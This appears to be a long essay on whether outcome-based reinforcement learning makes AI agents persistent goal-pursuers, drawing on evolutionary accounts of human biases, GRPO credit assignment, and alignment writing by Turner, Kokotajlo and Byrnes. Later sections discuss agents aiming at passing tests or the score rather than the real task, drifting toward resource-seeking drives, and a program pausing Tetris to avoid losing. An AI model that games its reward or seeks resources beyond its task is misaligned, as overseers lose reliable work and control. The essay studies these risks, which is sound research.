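In *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues extend this reasoning to a family of biases. They argue that laboratory tasks leave out two features of most natural environments: conditions vary across time and place, and they are autocorrelated, meaning that current conditions resemble recent ones. If food has a 10% chance each day of switching between plentiful and scarce, each spell lasts ten days on average, and today's supply is a good guide to tomorrow's. A rule that exploits this pattern will look foolish in an experiment with independent trials.

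Birds, insects and fish prefer a food source they discovered when hungry to others that are equally good or better. Hunger is a sign of bad times. If the best food source in bad times differs from the best one in good times, an animal benefits from favouring what fed it when it was close to starving. Gamblers who see winning streaks in random results may likewise be applying a rule that suits foraging, where a person who finds one ripe fruit will often find more nearby.

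Natural selection can also produce overconfidence. Suppose an animal must survive for many days before it can breed, and predators are either common or rare the whole time. If they are common, the animal will almost certainly die however careful it is. Its caution makes a difference only if they are rare, so selection favours behaviour that works best when predators are rare, and the animal will seem too optimistic about its chances. But this model explains little about why gym members expect to exercise more often next month.

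This gap is typical. Fawcett and colleagues list seven kinds of bias that might make sense in a changing world, but the list omits the failures at the centre of Salamon's essay, such as never checking whether a method works or never looking for a better one. If anything, an animal in a changing world should keep checking. The theory explains odd choices between foods better than it explains why someone spends ten years in a disappointing career.

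In *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) distinguish rules that perform badly in a new environment from cases in which researchers were wrong about the best choice. Only the former supports the second premise, because if the researchers misjudged the problem, the people may have been strategic.

### Evidence and storytelling

It is easy to invent an ancestral setting in which a familiar weakness would have been useful. Sozou derived hyperbolic discounting from uncertainty about whether a reward will arrive, while Dasgupta and Maskin derived preference reversals from uncertainty about when. *Hyperbolic discounting* describes another derivation, from fluctuating interest rates, which prehistoric foragers did not have. We therefore cannot infer from the shape of people's impatience which conditions produced it.

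Fawcett and colleagues recognise the danger and ask for predictions that could fail. They say a theory should name the species and circumstances in which a bias will be strongest. For example, animals that depend on nectar or fruit, which appears in brief local gluts, might show some biases more strongly than grazing animals do. Researchers could also breed fruit flies for many generations under different patterns of change and see whether their biases diverge. Dasgupta and Maskin likewise say that a proper test of their theory would examine the decisions each species typically faces.

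Selection can produce consistent choices where they improve reproductive success. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, gave male flies a choice between females from different genetic lines. The males ranked the lines consistently, so that if they preferred line A to B and B to C, they also preferred A to C. Their choices led to more offspring.

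The nearest thing to a direct test in humans is to study people who still live by hunting and gathering. *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues, 2014) did this with the Hadza of northern Tanzania. The endowment effect is the tendency to value an object more because one owns it. In a classic experiment, people randomly given a mug or a chocolate bar kept whichever they had about 90% of the time, although people choosing freely between the two were evenly split. Theorists had proposed evolutionary explanations for the effect, but hardly anyone had tested them.

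The Hadza live in small nomadic camps and share their food almost equally. In the years before the study, tourists had begun to visit camps near Mangola, where they paid for hunts and bought bows and arrows. Tourists seldom visited the camps that were hard to reach. Apicella and colleagues tested 46 adults from the camps near Mangola and 45 from the remote ones. Each person received a packet of biscuits and could swap it for a different packet, then made the same choice with cigarette lighters. The experimenter had chosen the first item at random, so people with no special attachment to it should have swapped about half the time.

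The isolated Hadza swapped 53% of the time (95% confidence interval 43% to 64%), while those near Mangola swapped only 25% of the time (16% to 34%). A difference remained when people watched a coin toss decide which item was theirs and did not hold it until they had chosen whether to swap. The more possessive Hadza are also unlikely to have simply moved towards the village. Only 3.8% of the social ties that the researchers examined linked the camps near Mangola with those across the lake, which suggests that few people had migrated.

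So a bias that looks universal among students was absent among the isolated Hadza, the group whose life is closest to the ancestral one. Mismatch is a convincing explanation only if defenders of the second premise specify in advance which feature of modern life triggers the bias. Otherwise, they could attribute its absence to mismatch, because an old rule should misfire only in new surroundings, but could also have called it an ancient trait if the isolated Hadza had shown it.

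Apicella and colleagues cannot identify that feature, because trade, new goods and contact with Westerners all arrived together. They suggest that people may need some notion of prices before they show the endowment effect. *The Endowment Effect and Beliefs About the Market* (Achtypi, Ashby and colleagues, 2020) provides some support for this. It reports that owning an item did not change people's beliefs about its quality or proper market price, and connects the effect with whether a sale looks like a good deal.

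*How the Custom Suppresses the Endowment Effect*, an exchange study among the Kanak people of New Caledonia, suggests another explanation, that the two Hadza groups had different customs about gifts. Hadza who knew Western manners may have thought it rude to return a present. This is plausible because, according to the Hadza study's *Online Appendix to Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (2013), the experimenter offered the biscuits and lighters along with her usual parting gifts and told people that the item was a gift.

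*Endowment effect in capuchin monkeys* complicates matters further because it reports the bias in animals that have no markets of their own. Apicella and colleagues suggest that the effect may have come from researchers training the monkeys to trade tokens, or that it may be an ancient trait that hunter-gatherer customs suppress.

The study shows that it is risky to assume a bias is inherited just because it is common in industrial societies. However, refusing to swap a lighter is very different from neglecting a life's ambition, and the study does not show whether the Hadza pursue distant goals better than gym members do.

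### Rival explanations

People may make mistakes because thinking is hard. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues ran three experiments and found that people comparing options tend to discard information about whichever option looks worse at that moment. This habit can lead them to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. But the researchers show that when noise in the brain's signals affects the decision itself, discarding some information leads to more accurate choices than weighing all of it.

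Such limits can be very simple. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that *C. elegans*, a tiny worm, moved towards one chemical about twice as often as towards another. When the experimenters added a third chemical, which only about 10% of the worms chose, their preference between the first two reversed. The researchers trace such reversals to the way one chemical changes a single sensory neuron's response to another.

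If people fail because their brains are noisy and slow, they should make similar mistakes everywhere. Mismatch instead predicts that they should do well in surroundings like those of their ancestors, because it attributes their failures to applying old rules in new conditions. Peter Trimmer, one of McNamara's co-authors, accepts that plain error is a very simple explanation for much behaviour that looks irrational.

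Another possibility, which Fawcett and colleagues mention as an alternative to their own account, is that the mistakes reduced reproduction too little for selection to remove them. Selection acts on lost offspring, not on lost money or disappointment. The gym members who overpaid probably had no fewer children because of it, and a prehistoric storyteller who never got any funnier may not have had fewer either.

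This is close to Salamon's own guess, and it suggests a weaker reading of the second premise. Humans may never have evolved the habit of pursuing distant goals, in which case their unstrategic behaviour need not come from an evolved rule that now misfires. This reading needs less evidence, but it is hard to test because it predicts little about what people will do instead.

A more radical rival explanation is that people mostly copy their plans from others. A gardener who plants tulip bulbs in October gets flowers in April, and it is hard for a brain to learn from a reward delayed by six months which of thousands of actions produced it. Copying a neighbour is easier. On this view, people go to university, save for a pension or start a company largely because these are recognised things to do. Cultures keep the routines that bring success and status, so people who follow them look like careful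 planners even though they have calculated very little.

Mismatch does not explain why people finish medical degrees and pay off mortgages, which have well-marked steps, yet drift for years when they pursue an unusual ambition that has none. The copying theory fits this pattern, but its supporters rely mainly on introspection and everyday examples. Someone also had to be the first to do what others now copy, such as planting bulbs in autumn, and people adapt what they copy when it doesn't fit their own case. The theory can therefore explain why most planning is conventional, but it doesn't show that people cannot plan for themselves.

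According to another theory, responding weakly to one's own success brings an advantage. In work published in 2026, Marta Couto, Fernando Santos and Christian Hilbe simulated people learning how to behave in games with others. As the Max Planck Society's *When noisy decision-making becomes a strategic advantage* explains, the simulated people differed in how strongly they responded to gains. Those who responded weakly learned erratically and often acted against their own immediate interest. The researchers then let natural selection act on the strength of this response.

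The result depended on the game. In the donation game, where players can give up some of their own payoff to benefit someone else, sensitive players learned to give less and earned more, so selection almost always increased sensitivity. The snowdrift game resembles a shared office kitchen that everyone wants clean but would rather someone else cleaned. Players who care less about a clean kitchen clean it less often and leave the work to more sensitive players, so in most versions of this game sensitivity rose at first but stopped at a finite level. In coordination games, the population could split into very sensitive and rather insensitive players.

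These simulations show that erratic learning doesn't have to come from a weak brain. But they concern strategy in the game theorist's sense, and erratic learning helps in them because of how it affects other players. They can't explain why someone fails to learn Chinese, because nobody else will do the studying for them.

### What the explanations predict for a trained agent

An AI agent did not evolve in the human ancestral environment, so mismatch gives no reason to expect it to have impatience suited to that environment. But its habits might fail outside its own training environment. If training often cut off attempts at unpredictable moments, Sozou's reasoning would apply to the agent too, and it would benefit from taking small early successes. Mismatch therefore predicts steady pursuit on tasks like those in training and odd lapses elsewhere. Unlike in the human case, developers can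 choose the training tasks and change them when they find such a lapse.

The limits on human computation apply only partly to AI agents. A language model has no noisy neurons, but it too has to act after a finite amount of calculation. If limited computation is the main reason people are unstrategic, agents should become more consistent as they become more capable, whatever their training rewards. A very consistent agent would then be weak evidence for the argument's third premise, which attributes consistency to being rewarded for reaching goals.

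Errors that did little harm in the ancestral environment should have a close counterpart in machines. Training on outcomes corrects a lapse only if the lapse tends to lower the score, just as selection corrected only lapses that reduced the number of offspring. Such training will discourage an agent from abandoning a task halfway, but it won't penalise the agent for having no aims a week later. The benefits of being insensitive should appear only in agents that train alongside others that can be left to do the work.

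The explanation based on copying applies most directly to language models, because their pretraining text includes people's descriptions of their plans. If human planning consists largely of shared routines, a model could learn many of these routines, and perhaps some human biases, without being rewarded for reaching goals. It should then plan best on tasks for which people have written good instructions and worst on tasks for which they have written none. Outcome-based training could also strengthen the copied routines that lead to success, much as cultures are thought to have done, but with feedback after each attempt instead of after a generation.

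## How training on outcomes changes a model

The argument's third premise is that outcome-based training selects for goal pursuit more directly than evolution did. Whether this is true depends on how each update changes the model's weights.

### One update

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) treats each token as an action. The situation is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the policy assigns a probability to every possible next token, often more than 50,000. In an agent, a run of tokens can form a command, such as one to open a file, and the computer's output becomes part of the situation.

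A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. Suppose the task is to repair a program that fails its tests. One update has four steps.

1. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, say eight. It picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the attempts differ.
2. At the end of each attempt, a program runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail.
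3. The training code subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the attempt's advantage.
4. The training code changes the weights so that every token in an attempt with a positive advantage becomes more probable in the situation where the model chose it. Tokens in attempts with a negative advantage become less probable.

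For attempt *i* in a group of *G*, with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*_G).

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. An attempt with the rarer result always has more weight in the training update.

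| Successes out of eight | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

To keep each update small, the training code maximises the average over all tokens of

min[*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *A*],

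where *ρ* is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and clip holds *ρ* between the two limits. With *ε* = 0.2, a token from a successful attempt brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20%. Many developers also add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, so what a model learned in pretraining limits what the updates can do.

### Which step deserved the credit

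Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, however little it contributed. Suppose in a successful attempt the agent listed the same folder three times for no reason before it found the fault. The update reinforces the repeated listing as strongly as the repair. If in a failed attempt the agent found the right file but botched the repair, the update makes finding that file less likely.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many actions caused the final result. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares it to running a business and having to judge millions or billions of decisions only by whether the company goes bankrupt.

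GRPO relies on averaging. If the pointless listing occurs in one success and three failures out of the eight attempts, its pushes add up to 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about zero. Opening the right file might occur in both successes and two of the failures, so its pushes would total about +2.3. Over many groups, the pushes on useless steps tend to cancel out, while useful steps tend to become more likely.

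This can take a long time if each step matters only a little. Suppose a step raises the chance of success from 25% to 30%. By the standard used earlier for comparing two foods, detecting the difference would take about 1,250 attempts with the step and 1,250 without it. Training doesn't require statistical proof, but the figure gives an idea of how much noise it has to average out. A training run can include that many attempts, which is far more than the number of children any parent could have learned from.

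Another approach is to train a critic, a second predictor that estimates from the attempt so far how much reward is still to come. An action gets credit if the estimate rises after it. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested an ordinary critic on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They stopped attempts partway, sampled several next actions, and completed the attempt several times from each to see which worked best. Then they checked whether the critic ranked the actions in the same order. Its rankings became less accurate farther from the end, and in the most distant third of situations they were little better than guesses. The critic was least useful for early decisions, which matter a great deal in a long plan.

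Their own method, SCALE, trains the critic to also estimate the probability *p* that the task will succeed. The credit for an action at step *t* is the change *p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ plus a share of the later changes. If opening the right file raises *p* from 0.25 to 0.45, the immediate credit is +0.20, whereas listing the folder again leaves *p* at 0.25 and gets no immediate credit. SCALE gives this credit more weight when the critic's predictions have been accurate.

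With Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model, SCALE reached a success rate of 97.4% on ALFWorld, compared with 77.6% for GRPO. It also did better than GRPO on WebShop (83.8% against 66.1%) and on ScienceWorld, a set of simple science tasks (66.5% against 49.1%). But the best competing methods, which also divide credit more finely than GRPO, reached 94.5%, 79.7% and 64.3% on the same three benchmarks, so most of the improvement over GRPO does not depend on SCALE's particular design. SCALE's attempts averaged fewer than 20 steps on each benchmark, which makes these results weak evidence about tasks with thousands of steps.

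Another of their experiments shows that step-by-step credit can make training less effective. On a test of using software tools, a version that credited actions only with the immediate change in *p* scored 39.75%, lower than the 46.25% scored by a version without any step-by-step credit. The full method scored 51.75%.

Critics bring intermediate signals back into training meant to reward only the final result. Training reinforces an action because the critic rated it as promising, much as Deep Blue kept its queen because queens usually help to win. Unlike human drives, a critic learns from final results and can improve during training. Developers also normally remove it afterwards, whereas a person feels hunger throughout life.

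Rewards that developers write by hand for individual steps are closer to evolved drives than outcome rewards are. If a developer gives a reward of 0.1 for opening the right file, an agent can collect it without repairing anything. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) observes that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. Rewarding only the outcome avoids mixing the two but makes it harder to work out which steps deserve credit. Evolution involved a similar trade-off, because offspring were the outcome that counted but were too few and arrived too late for an individual to learn from.

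### Time within an episode and after it

Developers can make a late reward count for less than an early one by multiplying it by a discount factor *γ* for each step of delay. If *γ* is 1, success at step 1,000 counts as much as success at step 10. If *γ* is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of its full value, and one 1,000 steps away is worth about 0.00004.

A discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect as a 1% risk at each step that the reward will disappear. The discount rate is constant, as it is for someone in Sozou's model who knows the risk exactly. Discounting at a constant rate can make an agent impatient, but it doesn't make the agent's preferences reverse as a reward gets closer.

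In group-based training, discounting can penalize a slow success as if it had failed. Suppose one of eight attempts succeeds after 100 steps, another succeeds after 1,000, and six fail. If the developer discounts each reward back to the start of the attempt, the quick success has an advantage of +2.65, while the slow one has −0.38, almost the same as the failures. The update then makes the slow route less probable. If both successes had taken 1,000 steps, dividing by the standard deviation would have restored their advantages to +1.73. The discount therefore causes this problem when the group also contains faster or partial successes.

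Training meant to reward patience thus needs a discount factor very close to 1. Even then, developers usually limit the length of an attempt, and an attempt that reaches the limit unfinished earns nothing, so a shorter route is safer.

Nothing that happens after the scoring affects the update. A code fix that passes the tests but makes later work on the program harder still earns the full reward. To change this, developers have to include later consequences in training. For example, they could give an agent a series of tasks on the same program and score the whole series together, which amounts to a longer episode.

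Natural selection favoured behaviour partly for the effects it had years later. Parents who neglected a ten-year-old, for example, could lose a descendant. A reward for completing a task does not depend on what happens after the task ends. It does not penalise longer-range aims either, and training on long tasks might encourage them as a side effect.

### How much a result can teach

The information in a pass-or-fail result depends on how predictable it was. If the chance of success is *p*, the result carries at most

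*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

This is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.08 bits when *p* is 0.01. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will succeed at least once in only about 8% of its groups of eight attempts, and it will learn nothing from the other 92%. Outcome-based training can therefore hardly begin unless the starting model already sometimes succeeds.

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information models get from training on outcomes and from pretraining. He estimates that for most of pretraining, each token of text provides about 3 bits of new information. An attempt at a reasoning task might use 10,000 tokens and provide at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. He guesses that an agent uses about a million tokens to attempt a task that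 takes people an hour or two, so the information per token would be about a millionth of what pretraining provides.

Ord cautions that these are upper limits on what a model could learn. Partial credit for unfinished work could raise them, and knowing whether an attempt succeeded is more useful than knowing how a hasty internet comment was worded. He suspects the scarcity of information limits the range of things a model learns to do more than how well it learns to do them. Early game-playing systems trained by reinforcement learning became far better than people at particular games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder for them to learn another. If he is right, an agent could become extremely persistent at the kinds of work it trained on without being persistent in general.

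It is also unclear how far developers can make up for this with more training. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more computing power to match the gain from using 100 times more when the model answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on this.

Estimates of how much information natural selection provides vary widely. *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (Kimura, 1961) calculates the rate at which information accumulates from the fitness a population loses while a better gene replaces a worse one. Kimura's figure for this loss, 0.199, corresponds to about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that animals had accumulated about 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the start of the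 Cambrian.

*A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript* (Worden, 2022) defends a limit that Worden first published in 1995. If each pair has *N* offspring on average, a species can gain at most about log₂(*N*/2) bits of design information per generation over the long run, or 2 bits with eight offspring. All the traits under selection have to share this amount, and Worden expects the brain's share to be less than 1 bit. At 25 years per generation, human brains would then have gained fewer than 80,000 bits in the past 2 million years. A training run with 100,000 attempts, each equally likely to succeed or fail, could provide more than that.

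But Worden's limit is disputed. In 1999 David MacKay calculated that a sexually reproducing population could gain a number of bits per generation on the order of the square root of its genome's size. For humans that could be about 10,000 bits. Worden objects that MacKay adds up the effects of different genes, even though one faulty enzyme can stop a whole chain of reactions.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, derive a more general limit. It can exceed Kimura's and Worden's by a factor equal to the population size if selection on each gene is weak. In their illustration, a population of about 10,000 gains an average of 600 bits per generation over a million generations, although they doubt that this happened.

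These figures measure different things, so they do not show that either process teaches goal pursuit better. Worden measures the design information expressed in bodies and behaviour, Hledík and colleagues measure how far selection changes the probabilities of different outcomes, and Ord measures how much a score could reveal. One attempt provides very little information, but a training run can collect results from far more attempts than a human lineage has had generations.

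### Genomes and policies

Selection acts on genes, which build a brain that goes on learning for decades. What a person learns is not encoded in the genes they pass on. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a slow process that builds a much faster learner and then plays no part while that learner is running. If checking one's work led to more offspring, selection could favour genes that made people more inclined to learn to check, but it could not pass on the habit itself.

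The main reason to call outcome-based training more direct than evolution is that each update changes the same weights that produced the actions. If attempts that include checking succeed more often, checking becomes more likely in the next attempt.

Reinforcement learning differs from natural selection in two other ways. The update uses calculus to find how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of the rewarded actions, while natural selection depends on useful mutations arising by chance. Developers can also compare many attempts at the same task by the same policy, whereas in nature two organisms differ in genes, surroundings and luck all at once.

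These differences weaken some of the reasons why drives served human reproduction better than the single aim of reproducing would have. Feedback on each attempt still comes late, but it is no longer scarce, because training draws on thousands of attempts. A pretrained model also starts with far more causal knowledge than a prehistoric hunter had. An agent might therefore do well by aiming at the result itself, with fewer substitute goals.

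Training is more direct than evolution only in some ways. It still scores a long series of actions by one result unless developers add a critic or step-level rewards, and it usually leaves out what happens after the task. The contrast between learners and policies is also only partial, because an agent can take notes and revise its approach during a long task. Training can therefore strengthen ways of learning as well as particular actions.

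### Reward and what the agent wants

Even a very direct training process does not determine what the agent will want. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, makes this point in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In the update above, reward only determines how strongly and in which direction the probabilities of actions change, and nothing in the formula gives the model a desire for reward.

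Turner imagines an AI that picks up rubbish while a person presses a button to reward it. The rewarded behaviour includes noticing rubbish, moving towards it and putting it in the bin. If the AI later discovers that the button causes the reward, it has no automatic reason to seize the button, because training has not reinforced decisions made in order to get the button pressed. An AI that cared about tidy rooms might even avoid pressing the button, because doing so could train it to care about the button instead.

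In the original essay, Turner wrote that reward strengthens whatever computation came before it. He withdrew that wording in November 2022, saying it was not true in general. He now writes that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations, which still does not settle what the agent comes to want.

Training favours whichever policies earn the most reward, but Turner argues that this need not produce agents that want reward, because it favours everything that reliably accompanies reward just as strongly. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, training favours reaching red objects as much as reaching the goal. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing creatures that want it above all else.

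His argument covers only methods that adjust a policy directly, such as GRPO, and he had not analysed what changes when training begins with a pretrained language model. He accepts that training on many different tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward, because such thoughts could help with every task. The argument is weaker still if reward often doesn't match success. If the tests for a program are poor, an agent that aims to pass them will score higher than one that aims to make the program work, and training will favour the first.

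When reward and success coincide, different agents can earn the same score. One might want the program to work, another might want the tests to pass, and a third might have learned to read error messages, edit the code and rerun the tests with no further aim. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) describes a similar ambiguity in evolution. If genes do not affect one another's value, a DNA sequence of *L* letters can record up to 2*L* bits about the selection that shaped it, but one bit fewer if that selection could have led to either of two end points. Equal rewards cannot favour one of the three agents, so which one emerges depends on the starting model and on whether longer tasks would make their scores differ.

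## Whether reward for long tasks favours a persistent goal-pursuer

On a short task, an agent that wants a program to work may score no better than one that has learned a good routine. Longer tasks could separate the two, because they are more likely to include a situation the routine doesn't cover. This is the main reason to think that outcome-based training will produce persistent goal-pursuers. The argument has four steps, which cover the difficulty of long tasks, the abilities needed to succeed at them, what training reinforces, and which kind of agent training can produce most easily.

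### From long tasks to a goal-pursuer

Suppose a task has 20 stages, and at each stage a command can succeed, fail or return something unexpected. The task can then unfold in about 3.5 billion ways, too many for an agent to store a script for each. But if the right response depends only on the stage and what has just happened, 60 simple rules are enough. Length is therefore enough to rule out fixed scripts, but simple rules fail only when the right response also depends on the goal or on something that happened much earlier. This is more common when the tasks are varied. For example, a rule to delete old files is useful when the task is to tidy a folder but harmful when it is to recover lost work.

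Mistakes are also more likely to ruin a long task than a short one. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the task. It will finish a 10-step task 90% of the time and a 200-step task only 13% of the time. If it notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, the figures rise to 99% and 82%. The same arithmetic applies to an agent with a 1% chance at each step of wandering off to do something else. Recovering from mistakes and resisting distraction can therefore improve an agent's chance of success much more on long tasks than on short ones.

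Since training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely, it should strengthen both abilities when the tasks are long, but it doesn't always strengthen them enough. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that stop before completing the number of items requested.

The claim about computing resources is the least secure part of the argument. An agent could get through long tasks with many habits, such as one for missing files and another for failing tests, or with a single process that compares the present state with the goal and looks for an action to close the gap. The single process takes less storage, much as Robson's ranking of 100 foods replaces 4,950 separate instructions, but it takes more calculation every time the agent acts.

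Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, describes how training could replace reasoning from a goal with drives. An agent might at first gather information and resources because it has worked out that they will help with its task. This reasoning uses computing power and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes it. The agent then gathers information and resources for their own sake, which makes it look more like a creature with drives than one with a single goal. Training probably favours habits for situations that come up thousands of times and reasoning from a goal for situations that come up once.

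The same forecast also contains a version of the argument for the general process. Its imaginary system, Agent-3, works alone for weeks as a research engineer, although only a tiny part of its training was on week-long tasks. Kokotajlo assumes that it generalises from much shorter tasks because it is capable enough and its training was varied enough. If that assumption proved correct, it would count against the view that trained agents are bundles of routines, because a routine fitted to a one-hour task would not obviously extend to a week-long one.

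Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he asks how an AI could run an innovative company for years or invent a new scientific paradigm. Random actions would almost never achieve this, and he thinks only two things could explain in practice how the AI finds the right ones. Either it has desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them, or it imitates people who already know what to do. He calls the search consequentialism, and says reinforcement learning and planning algorithms exist to produce it.

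Byrnes is mainly concerned with future systems that learn more as brains do, and he credits the abilities of present language models almost entirely to imitation. But his longer essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, also applies the point to them. It describes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers as selection for competence, meaning success by any means that work. Byrnes cites, among other evidence, a program that learned to pause a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. The example shows that such training rewards success whether or not the designer intended the method. It is weaker evidence of persistence, since pausing a game takes a single action.

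### The conditions that favoured drives

Drives served human reproduction better than a single aim would have because feedback about offspring was sparse and late, people knew little about cause and effect, and the link between each drive and reproduction was stable. If the same conditions hold in training, it should also tend to produce agents with many substitute goals.

Feedback on long tasks can be extremely sparse. If a task consists of 24 subproblems and a model has an even chance of solving each one, it will solve them all about once in 17 million attempts. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) reports a simulated task in which a model needed over 12 million samples for a single success. So although persistence is more valuable on longer tasks, it is also harder to learn from outcome rewards.

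Developers can avoid this by rewarding progress. *Progressive Point Matching* divides a problem into intermediate points and rewards segments of an attempt by how much they contributed. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) reports that its signals about individual actions can train a policy effectively even without outcome rewards. Like critics and hand-written step rewards, these methods bring back something like intermediate drives. So sparse feedback favours substitute goals, more strongly as tasks get longer. Training on many attempts weakens this effect without removing it.

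Causal knowledge favours a single aim over many separate drives. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI safety, points out that natural selection could not have aimed human motives at genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had the concept. A language model learns from pretraining what a working program is, what a test is and how one affects the other, so Rayo and Robson's model suggests that it should need fewer drives.

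Carlsmith adds that understanding a concept doesn't guarantee caring about it, though he thinks a model that has the concept early is more likely to care. His examples are helpfulness and honesty, but the same reasoning applies to less welcome concepts, since a model can also represent the scoring program and the developers who wrote it. Good causal knowledge therefore makes it possible for an agent to aim at either the task itself or the score.

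Designers partly control how closely a substitute is linked to the outcome. Kokotajlo describes an experiment in which a small neural network learned to find a piece of cheese in virtual mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the experimenters later moved it elsewhere, the network went past it and headed for the corner. If they had scattered the cheese during training, heading for the corner would often have failed, and training would have weakened that habit. Human evolution had no designer to change the environment when a taste for sugar became too reliable a substitute for good nutrition.

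But varying the tasks discourages only narrow substitutes for the goal. Information, resources and freedom to act help with almost any task, so variety will strengthen an agent's tendency to seek them. Kokotajlo suggests that an agent could acquire something like curiosity this way, or even boredom, since repeating the same thing is often a sign of being stuck. These broad drives might make an agent persistent, but they would also give it several ends to trade off, as people have.

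Natural selection applied the same criterion in every generation, whereas an agent in training may have to repair a program in one episode and book a flight in the next. An agent that wanted working programs above all else would be bad at booking flights. Every task requires the agent to adopt the goal in its instructions and work towards it until the end. Varied training should therefore favour the ability to pursue many goals persistently, which is different from having one persistent goal.

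### Why a model of the world is not yet a goal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a sufficiently varied set of goals over several steps must have learned to predict its surroundings. Predicting the results of actions is part of planning, so the proof supports the claim that success on long tasks requires more than blind routine.

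The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions, and that the agent can see the current state completely and can eventually get from any state to any other. Each action has fixed probabilities of leading from one state to each possible next state. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance, so with a *δ* of 0.1 it succeeds at least 90% as often as an ideal agent.

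Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action leads to a certain state. The theorem states that someone who knew only the agent's policy could calculate an estimate of *P* whose error is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

For *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 if the agent can handle sequences of 11 sub-goals, 0.07 for 101 and 0.02 for 1,001. Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as the ideal must have a good model if its goals are long enough, because with 1,001 sub-goals its error is still at most 0.07.

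The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which option it chooses. For example, suppose that a push opens a stiff door 60% of the time. The agent must push the door 100 times, and its first action must commit it to one of two outcomes, that the door opens at most 30 times or that it opens more than 30 times. A competent agent will choose more than 30. If an observer raises the threshold step by step, the agent will switch at about 60, which reveals the probability. The agent could not choose well at every threshold unless its policy contained that information.

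Richens and colleagues also prove that this holds only for goals that take several steps. If an agent's goals concern only the immediate result of its next action, the probabilities can't be recovered from its policy, even if it chooses perfectly. They tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

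The theorem does not show that an agent wants anything. The agent's goals are given to the policy as an input, and the same model of the world would serve opposite goals equally well. The proof also establishes only that the policy contains a model, and Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it does not show that the agent uses this model to plan. The result does not extend straightforwardly to most office or programming work, where an agent cannot see everything that matters.

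So the theorem supports the early part of the stepwise argument but leaves its conclusion open. If long, varied tasks produce an agent that succeeds broadly, the agent will have the knowledge it needs to pursue a distant goal. The theorem doesn't establish whether the agent will keep any goal once its instructions change.

### Coherence as a pressure

Another set of arguments, known as coherence arguments, holds that whatever an agent cares about, it will do best by giving outcomes consistent values and maximising the expected total. An agent with inconsistent values might pay to swap A for B, B for C and C for A, and end up where it started with less money. Many people concluded from these arguments that advanced AI would become goal-directed, meaning that it would consistently act to make certain outcomes more likely.

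Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that these arguments do not rule out any behaviour. A creature that lies twitching on the ground is maximising its utility perfectly if it values exactly that series of twitches. If every possible behaviour is coherent under some set of values, then knowing only that an agent is coherent does not help us predict what it will do.

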